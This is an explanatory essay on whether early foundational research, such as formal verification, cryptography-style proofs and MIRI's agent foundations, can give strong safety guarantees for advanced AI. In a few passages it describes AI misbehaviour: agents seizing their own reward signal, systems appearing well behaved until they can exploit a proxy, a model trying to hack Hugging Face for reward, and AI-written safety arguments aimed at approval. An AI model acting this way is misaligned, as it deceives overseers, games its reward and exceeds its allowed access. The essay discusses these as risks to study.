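# Can research done long before advanced AI give strong safety guarantees?

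## What a strong guarantee is, and what the dispute is about

AI safety is the study of how to make artificial intelligence do what people want, or at least do no serious harm. Most of this work deals with existing systems. Researchers test a model, find a fault, change the training and test again. A smaller group develops general theories of reasoning, learning, proof and explanation, and hopes to have them ready before much more capable systems arrive. Some of them believe this foundational work can support far stronger safety guarantees than most people expect. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, takes a similar view in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which describes mathematical proof as a "critical but underexplored" foundation for verifying AI.

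The usual reply is that the methods that work best in AI produce large neural networks, and nobody understands these networks well enough to predict their behavior in untested situations. A theorem about ideal reasoners, or about programs that people wrote line by line, may not apply to them. This obstacle is called opacity.

How far the two positions really conflict depends on what one means by a guarantee, and on which system it has to cover.

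### How a trained network comes about

A neural network is a long calculation. Its input is numbers that represent, for example, the words of a question. The computer multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed operation, such as replacing every negative number with zero. It repeats these steps layer after layer. A language model's final output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

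Engineers design the structure of this calculation, but a training program sets the weights, which start out random. The program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error as a single number (the loss), and uses calculus to work out which way to move each weight to make the loss slightly smaller. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. The program repeats this with new batches, through trillions of words. Later rounds of training adjust the weights in a similar way to favour answers that human raters or automatic checkers score highly.

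No one ever writes a rule such as "refuse to help with poisons". If the network refuses, something in its weights has the same effect as that rule, and it got there because it improved the score.

A neural network is opaque even though its developer can read every weight and replay every multiplication. The developer lacks an explanation that is shorter than the calculation itself and good enough to predict how the network will treat a new input.

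### The parts and grades of a guarantee

A guarantee is a justified statement that, under certain assumptions, a system will satisfy some property, or will violate it with at most a stated probability. For example, the specification for a lift might be that the doors stay shut whenever the cabin is between floors. The engineer needs a model of the lift (the control program, the motor, the door) and a model of its surroundings, in which passengers press buttons in any order and the power may fail at any moment. The engineer must then show from these models that the lift meets the specification. The argument will still rest on assumptions, such as that the floor sensor works.

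Each of these is harder with advanced AI. Nobody has a mathematical statement of "does no serious harm" to serve as the specification. The weights are an exact model of the system, but nobody can reason with them. The surroundings are the hardest part to model. A commenter on the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* pointed out that proving software secure against attack is a different task from proving that it threatens nothing else, because the second proof requires first writing down all the ways in which the rest of the world could be harmed. The programme known as guaranteed safe AI attempts this second task, and ARIA expects that people will "eventually" be able to build models of the physical and social world good enough for it.

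Arguments also differ in how much they establish. A proof shows that the property holds in every case the model allows. A probability bound allows for failure but limits how likely it is. Suppose a tester runs a system on 10,000 randomly chosen cases and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^10,000, which is at most e^(−10,000p). That falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher. This bound holds only if future cases come from the same source as the tests, so it no longer applies if the system is used somewhere new or an attacker chooses the inputs. An estimate is weaker than a bound because it is a best guess at the failure rate, with no theorem to limit how wrong the guess may be.

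A strong guarantee covers situations that nobody has tested and depends on few assumptions, all of which people can check. Even a fully rigorous proof can give a weak guarantee. For example, one can prove that a network will give one particular photograph the same label however its top left pixel is changed, but that result is of very little use.

### seL4, a guarantee in working order

Such guarantees exist for ordinary software. The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a single mistake in it can undo the security of everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* a computer-checked proof that the kernel's C code always behaves as the specification requires once the machine has started up. The proof covered about 7,500 of the 8,700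 lines of C, leaving out the 1,200 that start the kernel up.

They worked with three descriptions of the same kernel. The most abstract one specifies what each operation does but not how. For example, the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run. The second specifies how, so the scheduler goes through queues in order of priority. The third is the C code, including its pointers and packed bits. The proof links each description to the one above it. Let R(σ, s) mean that abstract state σ corresponds to concrete state s. The team showed that whenever R(σ, s) holds and the concrete kernel can step from s to s′, the abstract kernel can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds. Chaining these steps together shows that every possible run of the code matches a run that the specification permits.

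This implies that, under the stated assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never follows a bad pointer, and returns from every call a program makes to it. The model lets user programs do anything to the memory they can reach, so the result holds for malicious programs as well as careless ones, and nobody had to predict what attackers would try.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and 9 on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. It was 200,000 lines long, which Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts at roughly 3,500 printed pages. Verification uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another processor.

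The proof cannot show that its own specification is correct. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that a cynic might object that the code now has exactly the bugs the specification has. They answered that the specification is a third the size of the code and far easier to think about. That is true, but Sison (2026) notes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that what a programmer would expect from reading the kernel's reference manual is still not quite what anyone has proved.

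In 2009 the team also assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for several types of processor. The assumption about the hardware remains, and attacks can break it. In one, known as Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in the rows next to them. Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's original developers, writes in *seL4* that if someone can make the hardware misbehave like that, "all bets are off".

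Spectre and related attacks get past the proof in a different way. Processors keep recently used data in fast caches, so one program's activity changes how quickly another runs, and a spy program can recover secrets by timing itself. As Sison explains, the standard interface between hardware and software leaves out how long anything takes. A proof that rests on that interface cannot rule out leaks through timing. The developers' proof of confidentiality assumes that the hardware model captures every channel through which information can flow. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case."

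A more embarrassing example came on 22 July 2026, when the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced the repair of a flaw that let a program with enough authority crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors. Every earlier version had the flaw, including the verified ones. The theorem was still correct, because it had assumed from the start that cache maintenance was done correctly. Klein and colleagues had written in 2009 that they relied on ordinary testing for that part. Good guarantees fail in roughly this way, through something their makers had already listed as unproved.

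Writing the proof itself now takes people less work than it did. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to write the proofs that verified xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines. This took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. Unlike the original seL4 proof, theirs covers several processor cores running at once, the start-up code, the assembly code and sudden power cuts. The theorem rules out wrong output, but it does not guarantee that the system will produce any output, and it does not rule out leaks between programs. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or about 240 per line of code, compared with about 27 for seL4 in 2009. No human needs to read the proof, because a small trusted program checks all of it. People still had to plan the work, help design the intermediate specifications and make sure the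 final theorem was worth proving.

That changes the old argument that proof is too laborious for real systems, but it does not carry over directly to trained networks. Both kernels are a few thousand lines long. People wrote each function for a reason, and it was possible to state what counts as correct. With a trained network, specifying what to prove is a bigger problem than the labour of proving it.

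### One system, or every system

Much of the dispute over foundational research is about scope. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) examines the case for agent foundations, the attempt led by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to describe sound reasoning and decision-making mathematically. It expresses in logical notation a distinction drawn by Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI. Let P(x) mean "we can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how AI system x will act". One ambition is to find a theory under which P(x) holds for at least one advanced system x, which the researchers design from the ground up in whatever way makes it understandable. The other is to find a theory under which P(x) holds for all x, including systems that others built by methods nobody understands.

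The second is far more demanding, and Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, shows one reason why. The theorem is named after the logician Henry Gordon Rice, not the Rice of the 2022 paper. It covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the program has it.

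The proof starts by supposing that we have a perfect checker for the property "at some point deletes the user's files". Take any program A that cannot touch those files itself, and write a new program B that runs A to the end and then deletes them. B deletes the files if and only if A finishes. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any such A ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle that question for every program.

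It is still possible to prove that a particular program has a property, even when no procedure can settle the question for every program. The seL4 team, for example, proved that every call to their kernel finishes. They managed it partly because they had designed the kernel with the proof in mind. They kept interrupts mostly switched off while it ran, moved almost all device drivers out of it, and banned several features of the C language that are hard to reason about. Designers who can choose which program to write can avoid the ones that are too hard to analyze.

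The theorem is a weaker objection than it may look, even to the "for all" ambition. It rules out only a checker that is always right and always answers. A checker that sometimes replies "cannot tell" is still possible, and so is a theory that predicts only roughly. John Wentworth, a safety researcher whom Rice and Manheim cite as an open supporter of the "for all" ambition, compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the behaviour of a gas without following each molecule. The theorem also does not apply to a single pass through a neural network. Such a pass has a fixed number of steps and inputs of limited length, so one could in principle try every input, though there are far too many to do so in practice. The theorem does apply once a network works as an agent, with outside memory and no fixed limit on how long it runs.

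There are also many cases between one system of our own design and every possible system. In practice, the question will usually be about a single network that a company has just trained. Rice's theorem does not forbid a guarantee for that network, and xv6 is mildly encouraging because its developers had not designed it for verification. But a trained network may not be enough like a program that people wrote for the xv6 example to apply.

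This distinction clears up some of the misunderstanding in the dispute. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the "for all" version, although some critics seemed to be attacking it. Opacity is a direct objection to that version. It counts against the "there exists" version only if we also predict that companies will build very powerful AI out of opaque networks before anyone has an understandable design ready, in which case a theory of some other system would protect nobody.

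### Irresponsible, or fatal?

People who want proof, or something near it, before anyone builds powerful AI may be making either of two claims, and they often switch between them. The normative claim is that going ahead without such a guarantee would be irresponsible because so much is at stake. The empirical claim is that doing so would almost certainly lead to catastrophe.

The two claims need quite different support. A one-in-twenty chance of disaster would be more than enough to make the first plausible, though we would still have to weigh the harms of delay, since powerful AI might also reduce other dangers. The second requires disaster to be close to certain. Its supporters argue that powerful AI will change the world so much that a neutral outcome is unlikely, and that human values are so intricate that most goals a system might pursue would turn out badly for people if it pursued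 them hard enough. They add that tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and a system cleverer than its testers will find others.

Sceptics answer that this argument assumes a machine that pursues one fixed goal without limit, and AI systems need not be like that. They also expect the same faults to show up first in weaker systems, where the damage is survivable and people can learn from it. The dispute probably depends mostly on whether this second expectation is right. A system can pursue a decent proxy for what people want, and appear well behaved, until it is capable enough to exploit the difference. If the worst failures arrive that way, without smaller versions beforehand, trial and error is a poor plan. If smaller failures usually come first, the empirical claim is too strong, though the normative one can still be right.

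A more modest position treats proof as a sign of understanding. Engineers who understand a system well can usually prove something useful about it, so a team that can prove nothing about its AI probably does not understand it well enough to predict whether it is safe. On this view, the opacity of AI systems is the source of the danger, which makes it an odd reason to drop the research.

MIRI's leaders denied promising proofs of safety, though the institute has a reputation for demanding them. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that proving an AI stable as it rewrites itself would not guarantee safety. He thought the AI might work with such a proof, but that with no proofs at all "doom is guaranteed". MIRI also described the limits of proof in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). The paper's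 opening example was an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin proved in 1979 to be unbreakable by anyone who could not factor a certain large number. Cryptographers called such schemes "provably secure", and MIRI warned that the phrase can mislead. Rabin's proof does not show that factoring is hard, and it does not protect someone whose key has been stolen.

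## How early research can reach a system built later

Rabin's 1979 proof is still correct, and it applies to attacks run on computers that nobody had designed when he wrote it. But early research can still go to waste if the AI systems people eventually build are not the kind it was about.

### What has to stay true

A theorem applies to a later system if that system satisfies its assumptions. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to every program written since, because it assumes only that it is being applied to a program. Most theorems assume more. For example, a result about agents with unlimited time to compute may never apply to a real machine, even though it remains true. Theorems that assume less cover more future systems, but they usually let us conclude less about each one.

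A tool can be used on a later system if the system is in a form the tool accepts and is small enough for it to handle. The seL4 team checked their proof with Isabelle, a program that Lawrence Paulson began developing in 1986, two decades before the seL4 kernel existed. They could use it because the kernel was small and its C code could be translated into Isabelle's logic. Having a tool ready also reduces the work of making a system safe, so developers are more likely to do it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes this argument and cites the internet as a warning, because its early protocols left out security and people have had to patch them ever since. The paper also cites a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. That is a good reason to start safety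 work early in a project, but a much weaker reason to start decades before the project exists.

A good statement of a problem remains useful if later systems still have the problem and the statement captures what people care about. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined secure encryption: whatever an efficient attacker can learn about a message from its encrypted form, the attacker could have learned almost as well without it. Cryptographers still use descendants of that definition for schemes based on different mathematics. Good statements matter more now that AI can write proofs. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that computer-checked proofs remain "highly sensitive to how you've formulated the theorem statement", and that checking the formulation often takes a human expert.

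Researchers trained now can still help make a later system safe if they stay in the field and are willing to drop ideas that no longer fit the technology. Training them is the least likely of these investments to be wasted, but it is also the furthest from a guarantee, because it only shortens the time it takes to find one.

### When to do the work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gives reasons for doing such work early and reasons for waiting. (An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term potential.) His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so someone who works on it now may pick the wrong danger or approach, or may do by hand what later tools will make easy. But some work is more useful the earlier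 it happens, such as finding out that everyone is heading in the wrong direction, or recruiting people who will themselves recruit others.

Ord's remaining reason for starting early matters most for theory. Some research steps must be done in sequence because each needs the ideas of the one before. Suppose a job takes 20 person-years, 6 of which must be done in sequence. With n people, it takes 6 + 14/n years. Two people need 13 years and fourteen need 7, but a thousand still need slightly more than 6, so late funding cannot make up for starting too late to complete the sequential work. Ord (2022) later mapped the prerequisites of the atomic bomb and found that physicists and engineers had to complete every step in some areas but could choose among several routes in others.

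Ord was least certain about this factor. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and nobody knows how many steps a theory of safe AI would take. In 2014 he judged overall that specific research might well have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times its later value. He assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Twelve years have passed since then, so by his reasoning direct research should make up a larger share of the work today.

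Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford, argued in 2015 for putting extra weight on the possibility that AI arrives soon. If it arrives late, thousands of people will have joined the field by then, so one more researcher today will hardly matter. Suppose 100 person-years of work will have happened before an early arrival and 10,000 before a late one, and that the value of an extra year is inversely proportional to the total. An extra year is then worth 100 times as much in the early case. Even if the early case has only a 5 per cent chance, it should get about five times the weight of the late case (0.05 × 100 against 0.95 × 1). This argument supports working now, but it supports foundational research less well, because a theory that takes twenty years to develop will not be ready for an early arrival.

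By contrast, the economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people can do little about the safety of advanced AI until they know roughly how its designers will build it, so most of the effort should wait. His advice depends on his expectation that AI will improve gradually, which would leave time to act once the designs are known.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom urged early work on the problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Some of his critics argue that controlling an AI would require knowing how its goals form and how it would behave in a wide range of situations, and that anyone who knew all that would know nearly enough to build it. They add that no one has ever predicted how a major technology would behave, and made it safe, before it existed, and that people have always found the faults by using the technology.

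The first of these arguments is too strong. We can sometimes put limits on a thing without being able to build it. For example, the seL4 proof applies to user programs that nobody has written yet. The argument from history is harder to answer. A common reply is that early work can reduce a risk without "ensuring" safety, and that people have rarely tried it. That is a fair defence of early work in general, but not of the claim that it can give strong guarantees.

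### A worked example

Suppose powerful AI is 15 years away and its design will become clear in 10. Developing a safety theory takes a certain number of one-year steps that must be done in order. A team that starts today has to guess the design, and its finished theory has an 8 per cent chance of fitting the system. A team that waits until year 10 will know the design, and its theory has an 80 per cent chance of fitting if the team finishes within the remaining five years.

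If the theory takes 4 steps, waiting is ten times better, which is close to Ord's discount. If it takes 12 steps, the team that waits completes only five and gets no result, so the 8 per cent chance is the best available.

A third plan assumes that the first 8 of the 12 steps do not depend on the details of the design. The team could take those steps now, pause, and take the last 4 once it knows the design. If the assumption has a 40 per cent chance of being true, the plan succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, which is four times the chance of success from guessing everything at the start. The plan still fails if AI arrives in 10 years, because the 12 steps take a year each.

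The numbers are invented, but two of them represent quantities that people disagree about. Supporters of foundational research think the theory has many steps and that the early ones are general. People who point to the opacity of trained networks mostly dispute the 40 per cent, because they doubt that anything worked out without reference to those networks will apply to them.

### Precedents

Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, twelve years before engineers in Manchester first ran a program stored in an electronic computer's memory. His results have held for every computer since because he assumed almost nothing about the hardware, but they are mostly limits on what any program can do.

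Claude Shannon's theory of communication, published in 1948, is closer to what supporters of early research hope for, because it proved that something could be done. Shannon showed that a channel with bandwidth B, signal power S and random noise of power N can carry up to B·log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second with as few errors as desired, and that no method can exceed this limit. For a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 30,000 bits per second. Engineers did not find practical codes that came close to such limits until the 1990s, but they knew from the start what rate to aim for. Shannon had an advantage over anyone theorising about future AI, because telephones and telegraphs already existed.

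Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of their efficiency in 1824. In the theory's modern form, any engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_c/T_h of its heat into work, where T_c and T_h are the absolute temperatures of its cold and hot sides. This limit also holds for petrol engines and gas turbines, which nobody had built in Carnot's day, but it can't be used to predict whether a boiler will burst.

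People who want guarantees for AI often cite bridges. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The two figures come from different sources, and materials and inspection improved over the same period, so theory doesn't explain the whole improvement. Some of it surely came from engineers being able to calculate loads, but they developed much of that theory after a great many bridges had fallen down. Theory could also mislead them. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge relied on an accepted account of how a suspended deck carries its load. That account left out the twisting that wind can cause, and in 1940 the deck twisted in the wind and the bridge broke up, four months after it opened.

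None of these people was trying to prevent a distant danger. Katja Grace, then a researcher at MIRI, looked for cases where someone was. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists six features that make work on AI risk look unlikely to succeed: the danger is unlike earlier ones, few eminent scientists are worried, the prediction is complicated, the remedy has little other use, there is little feedback along the way, and the work begins fifteen years or more ahead.

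The physicist Leó Szilárd comes fairly close to matching the list. In 1934, four years before the discovery of fission and eleven years before the bomb, he patented the nuclear chain reaction and foresaw its use in explosives. He had the physics broadly right, but this helped him little. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Grace's study of the case, it is unclear whether he wanted the patent to keep the idea secret or to interest the military, and it did neither. He later persuaded many physicists to withhold their results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published, which prompted several governments to start weapons programmes. The secrecy probably slowed Germany down, but Germany was far behind anyway for other reasons. Szilárd and Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt led to a committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later American acceleration.

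The 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms, is a more reassuring example but a worse match, because the technique was only a few years old and the feared accidents could have happened at once. According to Grace (2015), *The Asilomar Conference*, the biologists faced a danger less novel than AI and had more eminent scientists on their side, but the risk was about as hard to assess. Every laboratory observed the moratorium that preceded the meeting. The dangers turned out to be "effectively nonexistent", according to MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the conference, though laboratories became safer in general.

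Such cases are rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six that somewhat resemble AI development, including those of Szilárd and Asilomar. These cases are also poor evidence about guarantees, because nobody involved was trying to prove anything safe. Szilárd's case suggests that people can sometimes describe a future technology's dangers in advance, but that a correct description does little good without a remedy.

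### Cryptography, a guarantee with a condition

Cryptographers have one guarantee that holds however skilled the attacker is. Two people share a random key as long as their message, and the sender adds the key to the message bit by bit. Shannon proved in 1949 that an eavesdropper learns nothing about the contents, because for any message of that length, exactly one key would have produced the intercepted text, and all keys are equally likely. But the two people need a new bit of key for every bit of message they send, so almost nobody uses the method.

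Everyday encryption relies on a different kind of proof. Rabin's scheme is a simple example. The public key is a large number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message m, the sender squares it, divides by n and keeps the remainder. An attacker has to find a number whose square leaves the same remainder.

Suppose someone had a machine that could do that, and take n = 77. We pick a number at random, say 10, whose square, 100, leaves remainder 23. We then ask the machine for a root of 23. There are four, 10, 67, 32 and 45. Since all four give 23, the machine's answer can't depend on which one we picked, and half the time it will return a root other than 10 or 67. Say it returns 45. The largest common factor of 45 − 10 = 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the secret primes. The same method works for any such n, so anyone who can break the scheme can also factor n.

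The theorem does not show that factoring is hard, and nobody has proved that it is. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly. People believe factoring is hard for ordinary computers because many able mathematicians have tried to find a fast method and failed. Like the tester's 10,000 trouble-free runs, this evidence comes from a sample, in this case a sample of attackers who until recently were all human.

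In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that American security agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat" but want the most sensitive networks to switch to newer methods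 at once.

No theorem was disproved. A proof that a scheme is secure if a certain problem is hard remains true when someone finds an easy way to solve the problem, but it is no longer useful. The weaknesses had been there from the start, so people who relied on the affected schemes had always had less protection than they thought.

The episode is also the best precedent for starting early. The two companies are moving their systems to the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Those standards exist because researchers spent decades preparing for quantum computers that nobody had built, and NIST, the US standards institute, called for proposals in December 2016. The replacement was therefore ready when a threat other than quantum computers appeared. The work carried over because the old definitions of security still applied, and only the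 hard mathematical problem that security relied on had to change.

Experts disagree about how far to trust the new problems. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, considers the assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky. Goldwasser, who co-founded an encryption company, is more confident. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that trust should come from how well a system withstands attack and adapts to discoveries. She notes that a recent AI-assisted attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks that unless AI undermines all the hard problems together, it has become good at this work at an ideal time, while the world is still choosing its new standards.

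Conditional guarantees work in cryptography because cryptographers can attack their own schemes for years before much depends on them, everyone agrees on what counts as a break, and a broken scheme can be replaced. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, draws the lesson that being able to switch algorithms matters more than trusting any single one. A conditional guarantee for a very powerful AI would be much less reassuring, because if its condition failed there might be no chance to install a replacement.

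### A forecast from 2016

Hanson's case for waiting assumes that people cannot tell what later systems will look like. Paul Christiano made a guess in his 2016 essay *Prosaic AI alignment*. He now leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. By "prosaic" AI he meant AI built with roughly the techniques people already have, without a deep new insight into intelligence. He thought it plausible that a large neural network could reproduce the fast, intuitive part of human thinking, and that adding simple mechanisms such as memory and attention could bring it to human level. He thought some variant of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, might be enough to train the whole system. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017.

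In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) calls the essay a good description of 2026. That seems right, since the leading systems are large networks, trained partly by reward, that use outside memory and tools. But he is judging his own essay, and it only said what was plausible. One forecast picked out after it came true is not much evidence that researchers in general can predict what later systems will be like, though it does refute the claim that nobody could have known enough to begin.

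Christiano was right about the design but still misjudged which research to do. He now thinks that in 2016 he put too much emphasis on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding of how networks learn, which he believes should be the large majority of alignment work. Similarly, the team in the worked example could guess the design correctly and still spend its years on the wrong steps.

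He expects even less to change between today's systems and broadly superhuman ones than changed in the past ten years. He also doubts that researchers will learn much by waiting to see how current methods break down. A model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to earn reward is already doing what a far more capable one might do to a government. So he argues that if new approaches are needed, people could do much of the thinking in advance. If he is right about the designs, Hanson's advice to wait no longer applies, because what Hanson advised waiting for has already arrived.

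### Leaving it to AI researchers

A newer argument for waiting is that AI systems will soon do research far faster than people, so a machine could later work out in an afternoon anything a human theorist works out now.

In his reply, Christiano gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI is broadly superhuman. In that case, he thinks efforts to slow AI development would probably gain months or years, though even four years is less likely than not. During that time, people would be busy with immediate threats. AI would speed up many things but could not replace human judgement, and its conceptual work might still be "slop" that looks good in the short term. People would also struggle to understand its solutions to unfamiliar problems fast enough to rely on them. He expects AI to help, but not so much that preparation becomes irrelevant.

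Part of this already looks too cautious. AI agents have written the proof for the xv6 kernel, and AI has found weaknesses in cryptography that human experts had missed. The argument from sequential steps is also somewhat weaker. A twelve-year programme fits into five years if each step goes 2.4 times faster, which is a modest speedup for current systems when the task is to prove a clearly stated theorem.

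Christiano's point about trust holds up better, and the two attacks of July 2026 illustrate it. As Green explains, the attack on HAWK was extremely easy to verify, because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and watch it recover keys. The improvement on AES was a subtle gain in speed, which nobody could confirm so easily. Even with a computer-checked proof, an expert would still have to judge whether the theorem meant what it should. An argument that a new kind of AI is safe would be more like the AES result, and it would be harder to trust because the AI that wrote it might have been aiming for approval.

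The research can then go only as fast as people can understand it. Suppose an AI completes each of twelve steps in a week, and people need three months to understand each result well enough to choose the next step. The programme would take a little over three years, which is soon enough if five years remain but not if only one does. People who had already worked through the early steps would need less time.

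Writing long proofs is therefore now the most sensible part of early research to postpone. It is riskier to postpone deciding what to prove, or training people who can recognise when a formal statement doesn't capture what it was meant to. AI may become good at that too, but someone would still have to judge whether it had. ARC is pursuing both plans. It is recruiting an engineer to automate its own research as quickly as possible, which it can do because it already has a research programme.

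## Designing a system from a theory of reasoning

MIRI's agent foundations programme is the clearest attempt so far to work out the theory of a reliable AI before anyone could build one. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematics.

### The gaps in the ideal agent

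The programme began with an existing theory from economics and computer science. In this theory, an ideal agent gives a probability to every way the world might be and a number, called utility, to every outcome, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out a very general version called AIXI. This imaginary agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and acts to collect as much reward as possible. No computer can run AIXI, but it was the best available statement of the problem that an intelligent machine solves.

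Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that AIXI solves the wrong problem. AIXI stands outside its environment and only exchanges signals with it, while a real AI runs on a computer that is part of the world. AIXI also judges its success by what it observes, so a capable agent like it would do best by seizing control of its own reward signal. Scoring an agent by what happens in the world instead requires finding the things people care about in the agent's model of the world. This is hard even for something as concrete as diamond, if the goal is defined in terms of atoms and the model uses quantum physics.

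Another gap is that a deterministic program will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what "what would happen if it took a different one" means. Suppose the program plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so standard causal reasoning recommends defection. But the copies will always choose alike, and both would do better if they cooperated.

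The last two gaps concern the limits of an agent's thinking. The standard theory assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. It also does not explain how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain how filling these gaps could make a machine reliable. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described perfect play as a search through the tree of all possible moves and replies. The tree is far too large to search, but a programmer can use the description to understand what a practical shortcut is approximating and why it should work. MIRI wanted a similar description of intelligence in general. Designers could then build a practical AI as a known approximation to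 a well-understood ideal, and would have reasons to expect it to behave well in situations they had never imagined.

A theory of reasoning was only half of a guarantee. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know precisely what problem a system is meant to solve, and why the practical system should solve it. They wrote that the explanation of why would have to wait until practical designs existed. So the plan depended on somebody later building a system whose designers could say what it was approximating.

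### Four arguments for the work

Supporters gave different accounts of what success would bring. Rice and Manheim separated four arguments that people on both sides had often run together.

The most modest argument is incidental utility, which says only that the research teaches us something useful about safety. Wei Dai, who devised one of the decision theories that MIRI built on, has defended such work as a way to understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. For this argument to hold, the insights only have to do more good than harm, but they might not, because they could also help people build powerful AI sooner. Dai gave this risk as a reason for giving up work on decision theory.

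The other three arguments are much more ambitious, because each also includes the claim that nobody can make smarter-than-human AI safe without this research, which is true only if the rival approaches fail.

According to the deconfusion argument, people are as confused about agency today as they once were about infinity, and they have to resolve that confusion before they can build a safe system. Yudkowsky has compared the situation to planning a trip to the Moon without calculus. The resulting understanding can be inexact, as long as it is clear enough to change what engineers do. Sceptics reply that experiments on trained networks, or cognitive psychology, might reduce the confusion just as much.

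The argument from precise specification supports the "there exists" ambition, in which researchers use an exact theory to design one system they understand. For this to work, the theory has to exist, people have to find it in time, and it has to remain useful when they turn it into a working machine. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, doubts that such a theory exists. Engineers can build several layers of theory on top of physics, but Shah expects any theory of rationality to be too imprecise to support more than one layer. Christiano has suggested that the details of good reasoning may be messy.

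The prediction argument is the case for the "for all" ambition, so it needs an exact theory that also fits systems whose builders ignored that theory. Of the four arguments, only this one would directly cover the networks companies have built.

### Logical induction

The programme's best-known result deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Under the laws of probability, an agent must be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. The axioms of arithmetic determine whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, so an ideal agent that is certain of the axioms must also be certain of the answer, without calculating anything. A sensible person who hasn't done the calculation would put the probability of a 7 at 10 per cent.

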